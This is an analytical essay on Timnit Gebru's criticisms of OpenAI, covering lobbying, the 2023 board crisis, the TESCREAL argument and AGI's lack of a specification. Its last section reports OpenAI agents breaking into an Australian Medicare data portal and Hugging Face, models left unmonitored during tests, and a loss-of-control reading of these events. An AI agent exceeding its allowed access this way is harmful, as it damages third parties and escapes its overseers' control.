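In *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (The Capitol Forum, 2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout wrote that the industry had asked for immunity from the laws against collusion, the overriding of state laws, and a special regulator for AI alone. The immunity matters to the November proposal because competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law. The request for a regulator is awkward for Gebru, who had wanted an agency herself. Her own comparison shows why the details matter. Americans can generally sue the maker of a brand-name drug even though regulators approved it and its label, but the Supreme Court has held that federal approval of certain medical devices blocks many suits over their safety. An AI agency could add to liability, as with drugs, or replace it, as with those devices. Gebru's position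 is consistent if she wants an agency that adds to liability.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to catalogue the signs that distinguish regulatory capture from sincere support for regulation. They sorted the ways in which AI companies influence regulation into categories, applied them to 100 news articles and counted 249 instances. Attempts to shape the public story and to get around existing law were the most common, often alongside the claim that regulation stifles innovation. Altman's 2025 testimony fits that pattern well. The method is less good at separating motives, since an honest argument against a badly written rule could also count as an attempt to shape the story. Companies do know things that legislators need, and one contributor to Semafor's debate argued that excluding them from policymaking produces "ignorant policy".

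Gebru's account can fit opposite outcomes. She told Duran in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had been amplifying their talk of danger to help them list on the stock market and win defense contracts, and that they were now using that talk as an excuse not to list. If both listing and not listing confirm her theory, neither is evidence for it. A company's response to a rule that would burden it is better evidence. OpenAI's record on such rules is mostly poor, but in 2025 it signed the European code of practice for general-purpose models, which Meta refused to sign.

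Critics often combine two separate charges. The first is that Altman wanted licenses mainly to keep rivals out. If so, he would likely have kept asking for them, but by 2025 he was arguing against approval before release. The second charge, that OpenAI prefers rules it can help write and is free to abandon, has held up much better and is closer to what Gebru said in 2026. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) similarly concludes that the government should regulate AI, but that OpenAI and Anthropic should not design the solution.

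### The board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's one internal restraint was its nonprofit board. Altman had told the Senate that a nonprofit governed the company, and a month later he said it was important that the board could fire him. The board fired him on Friday 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire both men and any staff who followed them, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board stepped down. Many of these employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, signed the employees' letter. Altman had returned to OpenAI by 22 November.

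The board crisis supports Gebru's doubts about self-regulation better than most of the lobbying does. The nonprofit had full legal control and no duty to put investors first, yet people with money at stake reversed its decision in five days. The directors contributed to the reversal by giving the staff almost no explanation, and employees may have sincerely believed that Altman was the better leader. But a board is a weak check on a chief executive if it can dismiss him only with the agreement of his staff and his largest investor.

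Black Enterprise's *'What If Sam Altman Was A Black Woman' Debate*, citing Business Insider, reported that many people compared Altman's return with Gebru's dismissal from Google. After others had raised the comparison, Gebru quoted a headline asking what would have happened if Altman were a Black woman, and remarked that the man who fired her was now "waxing poetic" about empathy for his colleagues, "so we know the answer". The comparison is imperfect because, although Google employees had also protested on her behalf, she led one team in an enormous company and could not threaten to take the business with her. Kimberly Bryant was a closer match because she was a founder, like Altman. The board of Black Girls Code removed her in 2022 after allegations of misconduct. She said that Black women who start companies rarely get such overwhelming support.

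Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, the only women on the board, left as part of the settlement. Adam D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers joined him. All three were white men. Governance specialists quoted in MacLellan's *3 problems with the new OpenAI board* (2023) thought the board was too small, too uniform and short of people who understood the debate about AI. Several leading women in the field, including Gebru, told WIRED they would refuse a seat, according to Fortune (2023). Gebru predicted tokenism.

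### OpenAI's governance since the crisis

In March 2024 Altman rejoined OpenAI's board, and the company appointed three women to it. They were Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, and Adebayo Ogunlesi, a Nigerian-born financier, joined later. These appointments dealt with the simplest complaints. Tokenism is harder to judge because it depends on how much influence directors have, not on how many are women. None of the new directors was known as a critic of the industry, and none represented the artists, data workers or migrants whom Gebru wanted to have a say.

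Toner explained the firing in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had repeatedly misinformed it about the company's safety processes. Taylor, by then the chairman, replied that an outside law firm had reviewed the firing and found that it did not result from concerns about product safety. The firm had found a breakdown in trust, but concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published a summary of the review but not the full report. Both accounts could be largely right, since directors can stop trusting what an executive tells them without knowing of a dangerous product.

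The same month, Vox revealed that OpenAI had told departing employees to sign a promise never to criticize the company or risk losing shares they had already earned, worth millions of dollars in some cases. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, but Vox then published company documents from 2023, bearing his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's shares, and it released former employees from the promise. Until then, former employees had a strong financial reason to keep quiet, though they were the people best placed to tell regulators and journalists what happened inside the company.

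OpenAI changed its structure in October 2025. It had planned to end the nonprofit's control, but dropped the plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the sort of external pressure Gebru had said companies need. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The restructuring also removed the cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft, and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. When the change took effect, nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to oversee.

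## Her argument against building AGI, from the 2024 TESCREAL paper to the 2026 book

Gebru thinks nobody should be trying to build AGI, so her objection would remain even if OpenAI had a better board or a stricter regulator. She gave her reasons most fully in "The TESCREAL Bundle", a paper she and Émile Torres published in the online journal First Monday in April 2024. In it they argue that building something nobody has defined is bad engineering, and they trace the history of the goal. In interviews she also accuses AI companies of promising utopia and warning of extinction because both serve their interests. These arguments don't depend on one another.

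### A system with no specification

Gebru thinks nobody can tell whether AGI would be safe, because nobody has defined what it is for. Engineers can check a bridge's design and construction because they know how much traffic it must carry, what winds and floods it must survive and how long it should last. They couldn't do this if nobody had decided whether the bridge was for bicycles or freight trains. In a talk at Stanford, Gebru asked why anyone would try to build something undefined that "kind of sounds like a god", according to The Stanford Daily's *‘Utopia for Whom?’* (2023). She called trying to build AGI "an inherently unsafe practice" and argued for "well-scoped, well-defined systems" instead.

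The people who want AGI disagree about what it is, as the comparison of their definitions in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* shows. OpenAI's charter defines it by the economic value of the work it can do. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term with a 2007 book, wanted a program with its own thoughts, worries and feelings, none of which OpenAI's definition requires. The Information reported in 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to consider AGI achieved once OpenAI's systems could earn about $100 billion in profit. That test could be checked with financial accounts, but it would not measure safety. Altman said in August 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term".

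Gebru prefers projects like speech recognition for a single language. In June 2026 she told Scientific American that she was inspired by Te Hiku Media, a small New Zealand organization that builds tools for reviving languages. In 2018 Te Hiku asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading phrases aloud, and within ten days it had collected more than 300 hours of speech for training a system. Such a system is straightforward to test. Testers play it 1,000 words of speech not used in training and count the words it gets wrong, leaves out or adds. Eighty mistakes would be an error rate of 8 percent. They can repeat the test with elderly speakers or a regional accent, then decide whether the system is accurate enough for a radio archive or a court. Gebru's institute has explored something similar with Asmelash Teka Hadgu, whose parents speak Tigrinya. Hadgu told Rebernik (2023) that the internet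 makes it easy to connect with strangers, but that he has no tools for communicating with his grandmother.

OpenAI once released a narrow tool, a program for detecting text written by AI. Because it had only one task, people could measure how badly it performed. By OpenAI's figures, it caught 26 percent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human writing. Given 100 essays by students and 20 by ChatGPT, it would have flagged about nine of the students' essays and five of ChatGPT's. OpenAI withdrew it in July 2023, six months after its release, because it was too inaccurate. In the public discussion with Torres that Truthdig transcribed, Gebru complained that OpenAI publicized what its systems could do but said little about removing this one. A student falsely accused of plagiarism had written to her.

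The obvious objection is that evaluators already test general systems one task at a time. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks the model completes half the time. In "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (November 2026), METR reported that this figure was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks. It doubles about every 3.6 months. These measurements are quite informative and don't require a definition of AGI.

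They do not answer Gebru completely. A 50 percent threshold is a sensible way to measure ability, but a system that fails half the time is not safe. METR's tasks are also mostly software problems, whereas a general chatbot's users may ask it for anything. Evaluators can measure performance on the tasks they thought of but cannot vouch for the others, so part of her argument holds, though not the broader claim that AGI cannot be tested. People are general-purpose too, and society licenses them for particular jobs, such as surgery or flying. A regulator could do the same with AI, which would restore much of the specification Gebru wants without forbidding general systems.

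The other objection is harder for her to answer. On 1 October 2026, according to Democracy Now!, she contrasted the industry's talk of "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" machines with the "faulty, unreliable systems" that she thought its leaders should be discussing. Seven weeks later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (November 2026). Given that result, it is wrong to take "faulty" to mean that these systems do not really work.

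The word "unreliable" is easier to defend. The Riemann proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so mathematicians can trust it without trusting Claude. Most work has no such check. OpenAI's "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier" (November 2026) reported that its agents, unaided, succeeded at 79 percent of tasks involving monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those involving writing code to serve models. Gebru gave her October and November interviews before the proof came out, so they don't show what she thinks of it.

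### From eugenics to OpenAI

Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the goal of building AGI come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces this argument. They trace these values through seven outlooks, whose initials spell TESCREAL. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres calls these outlooks "a central reason" that OpenAI and Google DeepMind are trying to build AGI.

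The chain begins with eugenicists who hoped to improve the population by encouraging some people to have children and stopping others. The biologist Julian Huxley, one of their successors and a president of the British Eugenics Society, popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957 for the idea that humanity could transcend itself. Genetic engineering later offered ways to alter people without waiting for generations of selective breeding. Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that Gebru and Torres call this second-wave eugenics. By the early 1990s transhumanists had their first organized movement, extropianism. Singularitarians looked forward to a machine that would improve itself until it far surpassed human beings, and cosmists hoped to spread through space and re-engineer the universe. Rationalists try to reason better, and effective altruists try to do good by similar methods.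 Longtermists extend that aim to the enormous number of people who might live in the future, many of them digital.

Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI to Goertzel, co-founded DeepMind, and Thiel and Musk invested in it. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the next year OpenAI's founders presented their lab as an open alternative. Gebru told Torres that the announcement made her so angry that she wrote herself a letter about it. She objected to what she called "Saviorism" by a very homogeneous group.

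Gebru and Torres place Altman in several of the seven categories, and decent evidence supports some of this. In February 2023 he said Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known rationalist writer on AI, was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. The same month OpenAI wrote that it wanted AGI to help humanity "maximally flourish in the universe". In 2018 Altman put down a deposit with Nectome, a start-up that hoped to preserve customers' brains so that someone could later upload their minds to a computer.

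None of this shows that AGI is a bad goal. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the idea of regression, which machine learning researchers, including Gebru, could hardly work without. The goal also has other origins. In 1955, two years before Huxley's essay, John McCarthy and his colleagues proposed to make machines that could simulate every feature of intelligence. The philosopher Seth Lazar has called the TESCREAL account "highly polemical" for leaving out such origins. Gebru replies in part that AI had eugenicist undertones from McCarthy onward.

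Her better reply is that the old attitudes persist and affect what companies do. Torres quotes the longtermist philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described the worst disasters of the twentieth century as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Gebru applied this to OpenAI, arguing that people who think on that scale can regard Kenyan workers traumatized by filtering ChatGPT's output as a blip on the way to utopia. This is a serious criticism of a way of ranking harms, and it doesn't depend on the history of eugenics. But it needs evidence that the ranking, rather than ordinary cost-cutting, led to the workers' low wages. Gebru told Stanford HAI in 2022 that subcontracted moderators for Meta in Nairobi earned as little as $1.50 an hour for reviewing violent videos, and Meta was not then presenting itself as trying to build AGI.

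James Hughes and Eli Sennesh of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies call TESCREAL a left-wing conspiracy theory that groups seven philosophies together despite their mutually exclusive beliefs. Hughes is himself a left-wing transhumanist, so he has a stake in the dispute and is also a counterexample. Brennan makes a similar complaint in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism. The label covers both Yudkowsky, who wants AI research paused indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks slowing it down will lead to deaths. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of the assumptions people make about AGI, shares much of Gebru and Torres's skepticism about the concept but warns that critics like them risk treating AGI's supporters as more alike than they are.

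OpenAI's history supports these critics. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who fired Altman in 2023, had ties to effective altruism, which Altman called an "incredibly flawed movement" that year. The TESCREAL label fits both sides, so it cannot explain their dispute. Torres answers that the two camps share a vision of immortality, space colonies and digital minds, and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. That is true of many of them, but whether to build AGI at all is a large disagreement.

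Globaia qualifies the argument by noting that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies, and that the paper's claim is about what drives the race. Ideology explains a good deal about the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI, when AGI had no customers and most researchers thought it fanciful. It explains less about the race after 2019, when Microsoft and then the rest of the industry had commercial reasons to join.

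### Utopia and apocalypse

In May 2023, Altman signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Gebru thinks such warnings make sense as a sales pitch for the few companies building the technology. She told Duran in November 2026 that the "coded message" is that "we, the good guys" will bring utopia if they control the machine, and that there will be an apocalypse if anyone else does.

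An email that later came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI fits this well. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". OpenAI had no product to advertise then. Three months earlier Altman had written on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He seems to have believed in the danger before he could profit from it, but he concluded early on that the answer was to build AI himself.

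Musk is Gebru's other example. She told Torres that he panics whenever someone else controls the leading AGI company, and that he announced his own, xAI, the day after the 2023 pause letter. She had the date wrong, but the correct one supports her point better, because Musk had incorporated xAI on 9 March, about two weeks before the letter came out.

This argument is in some tension with the historical one, which treats AI's leaders as believers. The journalist Karen Hao likewise told Democracy Now! that "quasi-religious movements" had developed in Silicon Valley. Believers can also be salesmen, and a man who sincerely thinks that only he can be trusted with a dangerous machine may be especially persuasive. But if AI's leaders are sincere, their warnings at least reflect what they think, and someone still has to assess whether those warnings are right.

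Many of the people who warn that AI could cause human extinction have no AI products to sell, which suggests that the warnings are not simply the industry's marketing. Connor Leahy, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, told Democracy Now! that governments should "criminalize the creation of superintelligence", which OpenAI's leaders have said they expect to build. Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely. He and Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047, the California safety bill that OpenAI opposed.

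When CNN asked Hinton in May 2023 about Gebru's concerns, he said they were not as "existentially serious" as the possibility of machines more intelligent than us taking over. Gebru later recalled him calling her concerns "minuscule", which is harsher than what he said. Taken literally, his remark is close to a truism, since nothing is as existentially serious as extinction. But how much attention extinction deserves also depends on how likely it is and what anyone can do about it. Gebru replied that Hinton and others dismiss present harms in this way while helping to cause them through the companies they work with. She was less convincing about Bengio, who she said had gone into "full-blown Doomer mode" after talking to Max Tegmark. She wondered whether scientists take up such beliefs to feel important, but even if some do, that has no bearing on whether Bengio's reasons are good.

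By the time she spoke to Duran, Gebru had finished a book, *Deep Unlearning*, due in the United States on 16 February 2027. Its publisher calls it "part memoir and part manifesto". It begins with her flight from the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea that broke out in 1998, and follows her through Stanford, Apple, Microsoft and Google as she loses her early faith that science and mathematics are objective refuges. The publisher says she blames "destructive ideologies and outsized egos" for much of the damage technology has done, and argues that people could have chosen differently at every step and still can. Altman took the opposite view in his email to Musk, that someone was bound to build AI and the only choice was who.

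### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (November 2026). OpenAI's models had also broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and by late September OpenAI had notified "dozens of third parties" about possible harm from its models, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *OpenAI's security fiasco explodes* (2026).

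The Medicare breach can be seen as the failure of a defective product, for which OpenAI should be liable. Several people took this view of the Hugging Face break-in. Anirudh Dinesh, in Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times*, called it a chain of poor human decisions and wanted people to discuss AI as engineering instead of mythology. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said responsibility lay with OpenAI's management and "not a bunch of agents", according to Yildirim (2026), in *Treasury Secretary Says OpenAI Managers Are to Blame for Hugging Face Breach*. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, relayed a New York Times report that strengthens the case. It said two employees had told executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests, and the executives had replied that testing had to move quickly to release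 the models on time. Marcus compared this to the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear collision, a danger Ford knew about from its own crash tests.

The other reading is that the breach was an early loss of control. The computer scientist David Krueger told Democracy Now! that such break-ins are "what we should expect", given how little anyone understands these systems and how primitive the methods for controlling them are. On this view, a better manager might have prevented the Medicare breach, but not all the later ones.

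Both readings are compatible with holding companies responsible. American law generally makes a tiger's keeper liable when it escapes, even if the keeper was careful, because everyone knows that tigers are hard to control. The animal's danger increases the keeper's responsibility. Gebru has long objected when talk of powerful machines shifts responsibility from companies to their tools, but Krueger's argument need not do that.

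The readings can lead to different results in court, however. Someone who sues over a defective design often has to show that the maker could have used a safer one. If Krueger is right that nobody knows how to build these systems safely, that becomes harder to show, and the rule for tigers would suit AI better than the rule for cars. The readings also differ over whether liability is enough. The prospect of paying for a minor breach gives a company a reason to monitor its tests, but it cannot pay for a catastrophe that bankrupts it or kills the people it would owe. The ignored warnings suggest that OpenAI had skipped fairly ordinary precautions, which favors the product reading for now. If agents keep breaking into other people's systems after companies have taken those precautions, Krueger's reading will look much stronger.

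Gebru's October remarks about faulty systems and existing liability law are consistent with the product reading, but she was talking about the industry in general, so they don't show what she thinks of this case. The breach is a problem for part of her argument, because a feeble system would not have got into a government portal. It also lends some support to her charge about marketing. OpenAI's leaders had spoken freely for years about hypothetical machines that might end the world, but the Australian government waited about three months to learn that an actual AI system had broken into its health insurance portal.
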